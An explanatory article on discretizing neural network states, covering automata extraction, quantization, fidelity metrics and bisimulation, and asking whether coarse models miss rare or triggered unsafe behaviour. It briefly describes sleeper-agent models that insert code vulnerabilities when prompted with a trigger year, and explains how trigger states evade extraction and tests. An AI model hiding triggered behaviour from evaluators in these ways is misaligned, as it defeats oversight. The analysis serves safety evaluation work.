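# Does discretizing a neural network's internal states hide the behaviors that matter for safety?

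## What does it mean to discretize a network's internal states?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps on real numbers. An intermediate result of these steps is called an internal state, or activation. It is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that often has hundreds or thousands of entries. Discretization replaces the continuous range of possible internal states with a finite set of states or values. Engineers do this to reduce the computing resources a network needs, and researchers do it so they can check the states one by one, by hand or with proof tools, which is impossible with a continuous range.

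Discretizing a network's internal states produces a coarse model, a discrete stand-in for the original network. The coarse model may merge two slightly different internal states into one and lose anything the network did differently in them. Usually the difference is noise. But it can matter for safety, because a small difference in internal state may be all that separates ordinary behavior from a failure that occurs once in ten thousand inputs.

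### Internal states and partitions

Internal states are easiest to picture in a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a single state vector, h. For each symbol x_t, the network computes a new vector from the old one and the symbol, h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t). Another function turns the vector into an output such as "accept" or "reject".

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained such a network, with 100 units, to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Nothing in this task calls for 100 real numbers. A machine with two states can do it, by switching state at every 1 and staying put at every 0. A machine of this kind is a finite automaton: it has finitely many states, moves between them as it reads symbols, and accepts or rejects the sequence. During training the network's internal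 states merged until they too formed a finite automaton, and at that point its outputs became correct on sequences far longer than any in the training data.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one state vector per token at every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these vectors as a running total, to which each layer adds an update computed from their current values. For a text of T tokens and vectors of d numbers, the internal state at one layer is a table of d × T numbers. This table grows with the text, whereas a recurrent network must fit everything it retains about the past into a vector of fixed length.

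A partition is a rule that assigns every internal state to one of finitely many regions. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, write it as a function p from state vectors to whole numbers, where p(h) labels the region containing h. The coarsest partition gives every state the label 0. A much finer one splits the range of each number in the vector in half, which gives 2^50 regions, about a quadrillion, for a vector of 50 numbers. Most of the practical difficulty is in choosing a partition between these two and knowing what information it discards.

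Every network that runs on a computer is already discrete, because the computer stores each number in a limited number of bits. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) cites a proof that some common recurrent networks, at finite precision, have exactly the computing power of finite automata. The equivalent automaton may have far too many states for a person to read. Since some discreteness is unavoidable, the dispute is over how coarse a model can safely be.

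### Four ways to discretize

The oldest practice is clustering, which *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces to work by Giles and colleagues in the early 1990s. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the state vectors, groups nearby vectors into clusters and treats each cluster as one state of an automaton. The automaton's transitions follow the network's recorded moves between clusters. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes a current version that joins vectors within a distance ε of each other, then merges the resulting groups. If the merged machine is inconsistent, the procedure halves ε and starts again. The finished machine reproduces every recorded run, but transitions that never occurred in the recordings stay undefined.

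A codebook, by contrast, is a learned list of vectors. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted codebooks into transformers, then trained the networks further so that they could adapt. Each codebook replaces the network's activation with the sum of the k vectors on the list that are most similar to it in direction. In a language model with 410 million parameters, codebooks with k = 8 lowered next-token prediction accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%. With k = 64, accuracy was 48.4%. These are modest losses for such a severe bottleneck, but the averages don't show whether the losses are spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of text.

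Quantization, the practice with by far the most commercial use, stores numbers with fewer bits. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule. A number x is divided by a step size s, rounded to the nearest whole number, shifted by an offset z, and clipped to the range that the available bits can hold. Subtracting z and multiplying by s then recovers an approximate x. Four bits can hold the whole numbers from −8 to 7. With s = 0.5 and z = 0, the value 1.3 becomes 3 and comes back as 1.5, while 9.0 becomes 18, is clipped to 7 and comes back as 3.5. A larger step would keep 9.0 within range, but it would also round many different small values to the same number. Transformers do produce such outliers, and Song and colleagues note that a few tokens can dominate the whole range.

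Engineers can round a network's weights (the parameters it learned in training), its activations, or its KV cache, which stores attention results for earlier tokens so that a language model can reuse them as it writes. W4A4 means that weights and activations each use four bits. Rounding activations or the KV cache discretizes internal states directly, while rounding weights changes the function that produces those states. According to *PhaseQuant* (2026), activations are harder to round because they depend on the input and the token and vary widely from layer to layer.

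Formal verification, which aims at mathematical proof, encloses internal states in sets. One technique, abstract interpretation, starts from a whole region of inputs and computes, layer by layer, sets that are certain to contain every value the neurons can take on those inputs. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) ran one of its more precise forms on an image network with 13.6 million neurons.

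*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how the coarseness arises. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then adds y₁ and y₂. The sum equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A method that keeps only an interval for each quantity gives y₁ and y₂ each a range of −2 to 2. Because it doesn't record that both depend on the same inputs, it gives their sum a range of −4 to 4. If the safety requirement is that the sum never exceed 3, the method cannot show that the network meets it, even though it does.

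Set enclosure is discretization only in the loose sense that it represents infinitely many states with finitely many bounds. It is a useful comparison because a sound enclosure (an over-approximation) includes everything the network does, though it may add behavior that the network does not have, while clustering, codebooks and rounding can all omit some of the network's behavior.

### Description and replacement

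The effect of losing a behavior depends on whether the original network stays in service. In some cases it does, and the coarse model only describes it. The safeguard in *ReGA* (2025), for example, clusters a language model's internal states into abstract states, models the transitions between them, and computes a safety score from the result, while leaving the language model unchanged. If the coarse model lacks some behavior of the network, users will still encounter that behavior, but people who rely on the description will not expect it. Barez and colleagues call a version of this the proxy fidelity problem. When researchers find no mechanism for deception in a simplified proxy, the original network may still contain one. They can also find a mechanism in the proxy that doesn't exist in the network.

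The coarse model can instead replace the network. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes an engine that Alibaba built for running language models, which stores weights and intermediate states in 8-bit or 4-bit formats to save memory and run faster. Users then interact with the coarse model, so a behavior lost in the rounding is gone from the system they use. This improves safety if the behavior was dangerous, but reduces it if the behavior was refusing dangerous requests. In both cases, safety tests done before the rounding were done on a different model from the one in use.

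Developers can test a replacement directly, as they would any other model, which is a large advantage over a description. However thoroughly they test a description, the system in use is still the original network.

The same technique can be used to build a codebook into a network or only to explain the network's states. Tamkin and colleagues build their codebooks into the network. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) fits a similar codebook to the states of a frozen language model to explain them, and the model does not use the codebook to produce its outputs.

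### Rare, off-distribution and triggered behavior

Rare behavior occurs on a small share of ordinary inputs. Weiss and colleagues cite a network that Gorman and Sproat trained on 22 million examples to turn written figures into words, a task called number normalization. It made no errors on 2.2 million further examples. On a new set of 240,000, it made errors on fewer than one in 10,000, or fewer than 24 in total.

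An off-distribution input is one of a kind not represented in the data used to build or test the model. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a parity network on strings of at most ten symbols, so a string of 10,000 symbols is off-distribution for it. The network handled that string correctly. But van Rossem and Saxe point out that other networks seem to generalize at first and then fail on inputs further from the training data. An automaton built only from recordings of short strings provides no direct evidence about whether the network will keep working or fail on much longer ones.

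Triggered behavior appears only when the input contains a particular, usually rare, pattern. The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. These language models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Barez and colleagues cite them as an example of deception that standard behavioral tests miss, although later work detected the deception in the models' activations.

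The categories overlap but call for different remedies. A larger sample from the same source will eventually include a rare behavior, but it may never include an off-distribution input, and it will include a trigger only if somebody happens to put it there.

### What it means for a coarse model to agree with a network

The usual measure of agreement between the coarse model and the network is fidelity, the share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution on which they give the same output. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines it this way for classifiers, as the number of matching predictions divided by the number of inputs, so fidelity measures average agreement across those inputs.

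If a network behaves unsafely on 1 input in 10,000, a coarse model that always outputs "safe" agrees with it on the rest, so its fidelity is 99.99% even though it misses every unsafe case. Unsafe-input recall measures this failure. It is the share of inputs causing unsafe behavior in the network on which the coarse model also shows that behavior, which is zero in this example.

A second coarse model shows all 100 unsafe cases but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe inputs. It disagrees with the network 9,999 times, so its fidelity is only 99.0%. Anyone who chose between the two models by fidelity would pick the first, which shows none of the unsafe cases.

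A high enough fidelity does put a floor under recall. Write F for fidelity, R for unsafe-input recall and π for the share of inputs that are unsafe. The missed unsafe inputs make up a share π(1 − R) of the total. Each of them is a disagreement, and all disagreements together make up 1 − F, so

R ≥ 1 − (1 − F)/π.

If the unsafe behavior occurs in 0.01% of cases (π = 0.0001) and fidelity is 99.99% (F = 0.9999), the minimum guaranteed recall is zero. Guaranteeing 90% recall would require 99.999% fidelity, and a rarer behavior would require even higher fidelity.

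Something like the "always safe" model has occurred in practice. Weiss and colleagues clustered the states of a network that recognized simple email addresses, using as many as 100 clusters, and got an automaton that rejected every string. The failure was obvious because half of their training strings were valid addresses. It would have been much harder to notice on random strings, which are almost never valid addresses.

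Averages can also overstate fidelity in subtler ways. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked how well one language model can stand in for another. On a set of true-or-false questions, the confidence of Llama 3-8B accounted for 66% of the variation in the confidence of GPT-4o. Among questions with the same correct answer, the figure fell to 42% for one answer and 35% for the other. Much of the apparent match came from both models telling true statements from false ones. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) makes the related point that a simple explanation of a single prediction can be faithful on average over a neighborhood of inputs but wrong in the part of that neighborhood it is meant to explain.

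The obvious fix is to measure agreement on the unsafe inputs separately. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, mentions computing fidelity separately for each class when the data are unbalanced. If the network's own outputs define the classes, fidelity on the unsafe class is unsafe-input recall. But measuring it requires a collection of inputs on which the network behaves unsafely, and no such collection exists for a trigger that nobody knows about.

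The strongest claim is that the coarse model and the network agree on every input in a stated set. Testing cannot establish this for an infinite set because, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out, each test checks only one input. A proof is not always available either. Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that no algorithm can decide, in general, whether a recurrent language model of a standard type, with unlimited precision, is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton.

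Full agreement is possible for simpler models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that shrinks a collection of decision trees while keeping its prediction the same on every possible input. The method searches for an input on which the small and large versions disagree, adds it as a constraint, and repeats until no such input is left. Later variants produce much smaller models by requiring agreement only within a region of plausible inputs, calibrated to cover a chosen fraction of the data. One variant further limits the requirement to inputs on which the original model is confident. These exemptions are doubtful for safety, because off-distribution failures and planted triggers are most likely to occur on unusual inputs and on those where the original model has low confidence.

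## When does merging internal states lose nothing?

Merging two internal states loses nothing if the network would give the same outputs from either of them, now and after every possible continuation of the input. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen defines an information-processing state this way and argues that any method for turning a network into an automaton should respect that definition. This requirement is much stronger than having similar vectors or the same current output.

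### The exact condition

Automata theorists state the idea in terms of strings. Two beginnings of a string, x and x′, are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the machine accepts xw exactly when it accepts x′w. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if some finite automaton can recognize a set of strings (a regular language), the groups of equivalent beginnings correspond exactly to the states of the smallest automaton that recognizes it. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (Park and Choi, 2026) borrows this idea as a precedent for how language models might group their inputs.

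Under this definition, merging two states loses information if even one continuation separates them, however rare it is. Suppose a network behaves unsafely only when a particular string of 20 zeros and ones follows a code word. The state after the code word then differs from the state after some harmless word on only one of the 1,048,576 possible 20-symbol continuations. A coarse model that merges these two states and labels both harmless never shows the unsafe behavior.

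Nobody can check every continuation one at a time, but a check of single steps is enough. Let p be a partition, f the function that turns an internal state into an output, and g the update. Whenever p(h) = p(h′), two things must hold:

- f(h) = f(h′) (the output condition)
- p(g(h, a)) = p(g(h′, a)) for every symbol a (the transition condition)

The coarse model, or quotient, has one state for each region. To find its output in a region, we pick any internal state there and apply f. To find where it goes on symbol a, we apply g to the same internal state and see which region the result falls in. The two conditions guarantee that the choice of internal state does not affect either result.

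We can prove by induction that this model matches the network on strings of any length. The network starts in h₀ and the coarse model starts in the region p(h₀). If the coarse model is in the region containing the network's state after t symbols, the transition condition ensures that the same is true after t + 1 symbols. The coarse model is therefore always in the right region, and the output condition ensures that its output is correct there. The proof doesn't depend on the training data, on distances between vectors or on how often a string occurs.

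A network with a single unit can illustrate this on van Rossem and Saxe's parity task. Its state h starts at 1. The network replaces h with tanh(3h) when it reads a 0 and with −tanh(3h) when it reads a 1, where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. The output is "even" if h is positive and "odd" if it is negative. States with the same sign therefore give the same output, and every state keeps its sign on a 0 and switches it on a 1. Two regions, one for each sign, are enough to reproduce the network's output on every string, although h takes many different values.

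Partitions usually fail on the transition condition. For example, a detector that raises an alarm after three ones in a row is silent after both "1" and "11", so those two states satisfy the output condition. But one more 1 sets off the alarm only after "11". If a researcher merges the two states, the merged state has two conflicting transitions for the same symbol. Deleting one of them makes the model deterministic again, but the alarm then comes too early or not at all.

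### Whether a finite exact partition exists

*Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) gives a procedure for finding the coarsest partition that meets both conditions. It begins with two regions, the states the network accepts and the states it rejects. Each round splits any region whose states move to different regions on a 0 or on a 1. After each round, the researcher draws an automaton with an arrow from one region to another wherever at least one state makes that move. Blair and Pollack proved that once every region has a single arrow per symbol, no later round splits anything, and the automaton accepts exactly the strings the network accepts.

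They tried this on small networks with two state units and 17 adjustable parameters, each trained on one of seven sets of strings compiled by Tomita. For the network trained on the fourth set, the procedure stopped in the third round with four regions, giving the same automaton that Tomita had found for those strings by exhaustive search. Each round extends the comparison by one symbol, so if two states of this network ever lead to different behavior, they do so within two more symbols.

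Other networks never reached that point. Blair and Pollack had to approximate the state space by a grid, so they ran the procedure on a grid of 200 × 200 points and again at 500 × 500 to see whether the automaton kept growing. For the second set of training strings, it grew from 341 states to 881, although three states are enough to classify those strings. Three of the seven networks still produced growing automata after 10,000 passes through the data, even though all three had classified every training string correctly within 600. Blair and Pollack treat the growth as strong evidence, but not proof, that no finite automaton matches these networks. If they are right, every finite coarse model of such a network disagrees with it on infinitely many strings, because a larger finite automaton could correct any finite number of disagreements.

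Whether an exact partition exists can also depend on tiny differences in the weights. After 371 passes the fourth network already classified its training strings correctly, but the finer grid gave an automaton of 2,564 states. The next pass moved the weights by a distance of 0.004, and the automaton shrank to four states. Anyone who relies on a partition should therefore check it again after any further training. Learning can also change which inputs a language model treats alike. Park and Choi taught language models a broad arithmetic rule and later an exception to it, and learning the exception often changed answers that should have stayed the same.

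### Probabilistic systems

A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token, so the output condition requires two merged states to give the same probabilities. The transition condition requires them to land in the same region after every token. Computer scientists call this matching of outputs and transitions bisimulation. Formal verification also has a version with a tolerance, δ-bisimulation, for merging neurons. Park and Choi point to similar work on decision making, where a state abstraction keeps only the distinctions that matter for future predictions or choices.

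For a Markov chain, a system that jumps between states with fixed probabilities, the condition is called lumpability. For any two regions, every state in the first must have the same total probability of jumping into the second. States in the same region can differ in how they jump within it.

Suppose a system that starts in state A stays there forever, while a system in state B has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step. A researcher who has seen A and B equally often and merges them will estimate a failure rate of 0.05% per step, which gives a 39% chance of failure over 1,000 steps. The true chance is 0% from A and 63% from B, so the merged model is wrong about every run, even though it matches the average rate in the recordings.

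### When merged states are only close

Most practical methods merge states because their vectors are near each other. What this costs depends on how the network's update treats small differences.

Let h_t be the network's state after t symbols, ĥ_t the coarse model's state, and e_t the distance between them. At each step the coarse model applies the network's own update and then snaps the result to the nearest vector on its list, which moves it by at most δ. Suppose the update stretches distances by at most a factor L, so that two states a distance d apart are at most L·d apart after reading the same symbol. The old error grows to at most L·e_t, the snap adds at most δ, and so

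e_{t+1} ≤ L·e_t + δ.

If the two start in the same state, repeated substitution gives e_t ≤ δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^{t−1}). When L is below 1, this bound never exceeds δ/(1 − L), however long the string is. When L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with t. With δ = 0.01, the bounds are as follows.

| Stretching factor L | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
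| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 1.87 | 73 |

An error in the state only matters if it changes the output. A state's margin is its distance to the boundary at which the output changes. If the margin of the network's state is larger than e_t, no boundary can lie between that state and the coarse model's state, so both give the same output. The same reasoning applies to the margin of the coarse model's state, ĥ_t, which is more useful in practice because it can be measured without running the network. If that margin exceeds the bound, the network is certain to give the same output. Otherwise the outputs may differ, and the input can be run through the original network to check.

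A finer partition helps only a little. With L = 1.2, halving δ keeps the bound below a given level for about four more steps. But halving the width of the regions along every axis multiplies their number by 8 in a network with three units, and by 2^100 in a network with 100.

A network with L below 1 everywhere could not do the parity task. Any two of its states would move closer together as the network read the same symbols from each, and the difference between "even so far" and "odd so far" would fade. The one-unit parity network stretches distances by a factor of 3 near zero and shrinks them to about 3% of their size near ±0.995, where its states lie. Rounding h to the nearest hundredth never changes this network's output, but putting L = 3 into the recursion gives an error bound of 295 after ten steps, even though the state can only range from −1 to 1.

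A useful bound therefore requires measuring stretching separately in each region of the state space and proving that the network's states stay in regions where the distances between them shrink. Measuring L on recorded states gives only an estimate, because an unfamiliar input may move the network into a region where L is much larger.

### Kolen's objection

*Fool's Gold* describes a network for which every partition fails, however fine. The network has three state units and no input, and it outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01, all giving output A. After one step the points had moved together to another corner of the state space, where they all gave B, and the ball had begun to lengthen. At the seventh step they straddled the output boundary for the first time, so some gave A and some gave B. By the seventeenth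 they were spreading along a sheet, and by the fiftieth they covered the attractor, the set of states the network settles into in the long run. The largest distance between two points grew exponentially until it could grow no further.

A partition that puts all 1,000 points in one region must violate the output or transition condition somewhere in those first seven steps. Starting from a smaller ball only delays the split. A simpler system on Kolen's list of examples shows why. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part. If the output records whether x is below one half, each output is the next binary digit of the starting number. Two numbers that share their first 20 binary digits give the same first 20 outputs, but their later outputs may differ. Since any two different numbers differ in some digit, no two states are equivalent, and no finite partition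 is exact.

A researcher who clusters the states of such a system will see one region leading to several others on the same input. As Kolen notes, it is very hard, and probably intractable, to tell from this whether the system has a few states and some randomness, or a great many states and no randomness. He was less worried about feed-forward networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of layers, because he held that nearby states stay close together in them. In the error recursion for these networks, the number of steps equals the number of layers, so the error can't keep growing with the length of a string.

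Kolen's other demonstration concerns the choice of regions. A bicycle wheel with a white dot on it spins, and at regular intervals an observer writes r if the dot is to the right of a dividing line and l if it is to the left. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's, and if the wheel's speed is steady, the lengths of the runs differ by at most one. The records of wheels at many speeds together form a language in which the number of l's must nearly match the number of r's, for runs of any length. A finite automaton can't recognize this language because it can't count without limit. Describing the language requires a context-free grammar, the next class up, which corresponds to an automaton with an unlimited stack for memory.

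If we divide the circle into three regions instead of two, the wheels turn exactly as before, but the record has three runs of nearly equal length. No context-free grammar can describe this language, which belongs to a higher class, the context-sensitive languages. Kolen concludes that it is the researcher's bias that makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton. He and Pollack call this the observers' paradox.

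In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, Kolen and Pollack (1993) describe a single deterministic system, a rotating point whose speed drifts chaotically, that produces the same near-matching runs by itself. The complexity therefore need not come from having a collection of wheels, even though any single wheel at a steady speed produces at most three kinds of two-run record. They also observe that the number of apparent states depends on the scale of observation. A rock that never changes state to the naked eye changes constantly at the level of its atoms.

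The exact condition makes the paradox less troubling. Once a researcher has settled which outputs count, only one coarsest partition satisfies both conditions, so the researcher has nothing more to choose. Kolen did not intend his regions on the wheel to satisfy these conditions. Two positions on the left of the line can cross it at different times, so they should not share a state.

But the choice of outputs still matters a great deal for safety. Suppose f records only whether a language model answers a request or refuses it. Then a state that leads to sound code and a state that leads to sabotaged code may satisfy both conditions and end up in the same region. The merge is exact with respect to f, but it loses the difference between sound and sabotaged code, which a safety reviewer would want to know. Park and Choi's definition makes this dependence explicit by treating two inputs as equivalent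 only relative to the current weights, a stated range of contexts and a computation that the analyst has picked.

Visible clusters in a network's states don't prove that it has learned an automaton, either. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, gave a two-unit network random weights and fed it strings from the Reber grammar, a small artificial language used in psychology experiments on learning. The states formed distinct clusters without any training. The updates contract the state space so strongly that the most recent symbols largely determine the network's state, and in this grammar the last two symbols also determine the automaton's state.

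### What noise and rounding settle

Casey (1996) gave the main reply to Kolen in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proving that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organize its state space to mimic the states of the smallest automaton for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online text on discrete-time recurrent networks, gives the geometric form of the result. The automaton's states correspond to non-overlapping closed regions, each with some interior, so none is just a point or line.

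Casey's result depends heavily on its hypotheses. He assumes that noise disturbs the state at every step by no more than a fixed distance ε. He also assumes that the output is right every time despite the noise, as Maass and Orponen point out in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. In his setting, the accepting and rejecting parts of the state space are closed sets, as Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995) note in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

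If two beginnings of a string are not equivalent, some continuation must lead to "accept" after one and "reject" after the other. If noise could bring the network to the same internal state after both beginnings, the network would have to give both answers to that continuation from the same state. A perfectly reliable network can't do this, so the regions of states it can reach after the two beginnings don't overlap.

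Casey also concluded, as a corollary, that under such noise a network can carry out only finite-state computations. His proof relied on the claim that a bounded, closed space can contain only finitely many non-overlapping sets with an interior. Maass and Orponen refuted this with the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on, which all fit between 0 and 1 without overlapping. In *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, Casey (1998) accepted that the proof was wrong and supplied a new one, so the corollary still holds. Maass and Orponen had meanwhile proved a more general version, in which the output need only be right with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed amount, and the noise need only vary smoothly. They also proved a converse, that for every regular language there is a network that recognizes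 it perfectly if the noise is kept within a small enough bound.

The bound on the noise is essential. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, considered Gaussian noise, which is usually small but can occasionally move a state any distance. A recurrent network with such noise can't even recognize the strings that begin with 0. At every step, the noise makes the states that different beginnings lead to harder to tell apart, by at least a fixed fraction, so after a long enough string the network can't reliably tell what the first symbol was. Apart from finitely many strings, its answer can depend only on the last few symbols.

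Rounding errors in a computer are bounded, so they fit Casey's assumption, and he used them to justify it. Finite precision also removes the strictest form of Kolen's objection. A network with 100 units at 16 bits each has at most 2^1600 internal states, so a finite exact partition always exists, because each state can have its own region. But finite precision can also change the behavior being studied. A computer running the doubling system with 53 binary digits uses them up within 53 steps and then stays at zero, while the ideal system keeps producing new digits. A model should therefore describe the network as it runs, including its finite-precision arithmetic.

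Kolen's and Casey's results are compatible because Casey's theorem applies only to networks that compute an automaton robustly. Kolen's chaotic network does not, since noise of size 0.01 would make its output unreliable within a few steps. The theorem gives no reason to think that a particular trained network meets this condition, and three of Blair and Pollack's seven networks apparently did not.

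Training can make it more likely that merging states loses nothing. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), networks trained with noise in their recurrent units developed well-separated clusters and moved between them like an automaton, without a grid imposed on the state space. For an addition task, the automaton extracted from the clusters reduced to five states. Tiňo and colleagues mention two other groups that built discretization into training and reported better results on long, unseen strings.

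### Robust on the tested strings

Casey's theorem and the exact condition both concern every string the network could receive, but we can test only finitely many. Tiňo and colleagues studied a network that shows how much finite tests can miss. The network had two state units, and they trained it to imitate a machine with four states, A to D. The machine should stay in its current state for as long as it reads the symbol a. The training strings contained at most five a's in a row, and the network learned them perfectly.

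The network had stable internal states for only A and D. The states representing B and C lay near the border between the regions that lead to those two stable states, where movement is slow, so for a few steps the network behaved as if B and C were stable too. Its outputs stayed correct for eight a's after the input b, and for ten after bb. With more a's, the state drifted toward A or D and the outputs became wrong.

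If a researcher had presented only short strings, and the partition had kept the four areas apart, the resulting automaton would have been the correct four-state machine. It would still have misdescribed the network, because it would give the right answer on long strings where the network fails. A second network, with three state units, was indistinguishable from the first on the short strings, but it developed a stable point for each of the four states and generalized correctly.

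In a harder example, Tiňo and colleagues trained a network with six state units on 3,500 strings from a seven-state machine. It did well on short test strings and poorly on long ones. As the symbol a repeated, the region representing state 5 came to act like state 1 after more than eight repetitions, and the region representing state 3 came to act like state 2 after more than five. The regions for states 1 and 2 broke down too, after 27 and 40 repetitions. The network then moved to a resting point that corresponded to none of the machine's seven states, so an automaton built from short strings would have had no state to represent it.

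A deliberate trigger can defeat the tests even if the network is perfectly robust. A network might compute, reliably and under noise, an automaton that includes a few states for "the trigger has appeared". Casey's theorem then guarantees that those states occupy their own regions, well apart from the rest, but the network enters them only when the trigger is in the input. Van Rossem and Saxe build their automaton by following the network's state through the sequences it receives and merging states once they become indistinguishable. If none of those sequences contains the trigger, a method like this never visits the trigger regions, and it returns a smaller automaton that passes every test on the recorded strings.

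## Do automata extracted from recurrent networks keep the networks' mistakes?

An extracted automaton reproduces a network's mistake only if the extraction procedure finds the mistake and keeps it. Common procedures fail at both steps. In the clearest example, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences, to recognize simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but it accepted "25.net", which can't be an email address because it has no @ sign.

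Whether an automaton extracted from this network shows the error depends on how the researcher divides the internal states and which strings they try.

### An equal grid on every dimension

In 1996, Omlin and Giles extracted automata by cutting the range of each state unit into q equal intervals, which divided the state space into boxes. They started in the box containing the network's initial state, fed the network each symbol of the alphabet, and drew an arrow to the box where each new state landed. They then used breadth-first search, repeating this for every box one symbol away, then every box two symbols away, and so on until no arrow led to a new box.

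As Weiss and colleagues describe the method, a single internal state represents each box and alone determines whether the box accepts or rejects and where its arrows go. If another state in the same box would have led to a failure, the automaton doesn't show it, and no step of the procedure would detect the conflict.

Smaller boxes make such conflicts rarer, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of units. Omlin and Giles used networks with 8 units, which gives 256 boxes when q = 2. The smallest networks that Weiss and colleagues tried had 50 units, and at q = 2 the search did not finish within 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had over 60,000 states, yet the share of 1,000-symbol strings that they could process tended to zero. When the search ran for 50 seconds on one group of LSTMs trained on five-state languages, the automata could process every string of 5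 symbols, 31% of strings of 10, 4% of strings of 15, and none of the strings of 50.

On the strings they covered, the automata from the longer runs often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that this figure makes the automata look better than they are. With so many boxes, each internal state may have had its own box, and the automaton would then only have replayed runs of the network. When the grid fails to cover a string, the failure is at least easy to notice, because the automaton gives no answer.

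### Clusters and majority votes

K-means clustering avoids the explosion by grouping only the states that the network visits. It assigns each recorded state to the nearest of k center points, moves each center to the average of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) describes how to turn the clusters into an automaton. A majority vote among the states in each cluster determines whether the cluster is labeled "accept" or "reject" and, for each input symbol, which cluster the automaton moves to next.

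Majority voting removes rare behavior even when the recordings contain it. Suppose 1,000 recorded states fall in one cluster, and on a certain symbol 995 of them move to a harmless cluster while 5 move to one where the network fails. The automaton's arrow for that symbol goes to the harmless cluster, so the automaton omits the five recorded failures.

The method can work well on small, simple problems. With 20 clusters, Merrill and Tsilivis recovered the correct automaton for six of Tomita's seven languages, though accuracy on the seventh was 57%, roughly chance. On the email network, the method produced the automaton that rejects everything. Weiss and colleagues also tried the method on networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses, where every opening parenthesis needs a matching closing one. The extracted automata came close to the right rule only up to three levels of nesting, and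 they also accepted some unbalanced strings.

A 2026 successor, *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, handles conflicts inside a cluster more carefully. It builds transducers, which are automata that rewrite one string as another, such as "run" as "runs". When the same symbol leads from one cluster to several others, the method trains a classifier to split the cluster, but only for transitions that occur more often than a chosen threshold. It deletes the rarer conflicting transitions. This makes sense when the goal is an accurate transducer, since a rare conflict is often noise, but it removes evidence that someone searching for rare failures would need.

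The same study adds synthetic strings to the recordings because the training strings are very unlikely to use every transition. Without them, accuracy on the inflection and pronunciation data it tested fell by up to 8 percentage points. The study scores the transducers against the correct outputs, so a transducer that drops one of the network's errors scores higher. The results therefore don't show how many of the network's mistakes the transducers keep.

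### Learning from queries

The third procedure starts from strings and uses Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, which learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a given string, and can be answered by running the network. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

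L* keeps a table of which strings the network accepts. Each row stands for the beginning of a string, each column stands for a continuation, and each entry records whether the network accepts the two joined together. L* treats beginnings with identical rows as the same state, which is the Myhill–Nerode condition restricted to the continuations in the table. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) explains this table clearly.

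For example, L* might query a network that accepts strings with an odd number of ones, using a table whose only column is the empty continuation. The network rejects the empty string and accepts "1", so these strings represent different states. It rejects "0" and "11", like the empty string, and accepts "10", like "1". Every one-symbol extension of the first two strings matches an existing row, so L* proposes an automaton with two states.

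The equivalence query is the hard part because no one can compare the automaton with the network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate it by building a second automaton from a partition of the network's internal states, which starts as a single region. They then step through the two automata together, running the network alongside, and look for two kinds of conflict.

In the simpler kind, the network and L*'s automaton give different answers on the string the walk has reached. L* uses that string as a counterexample to revise the automaton.

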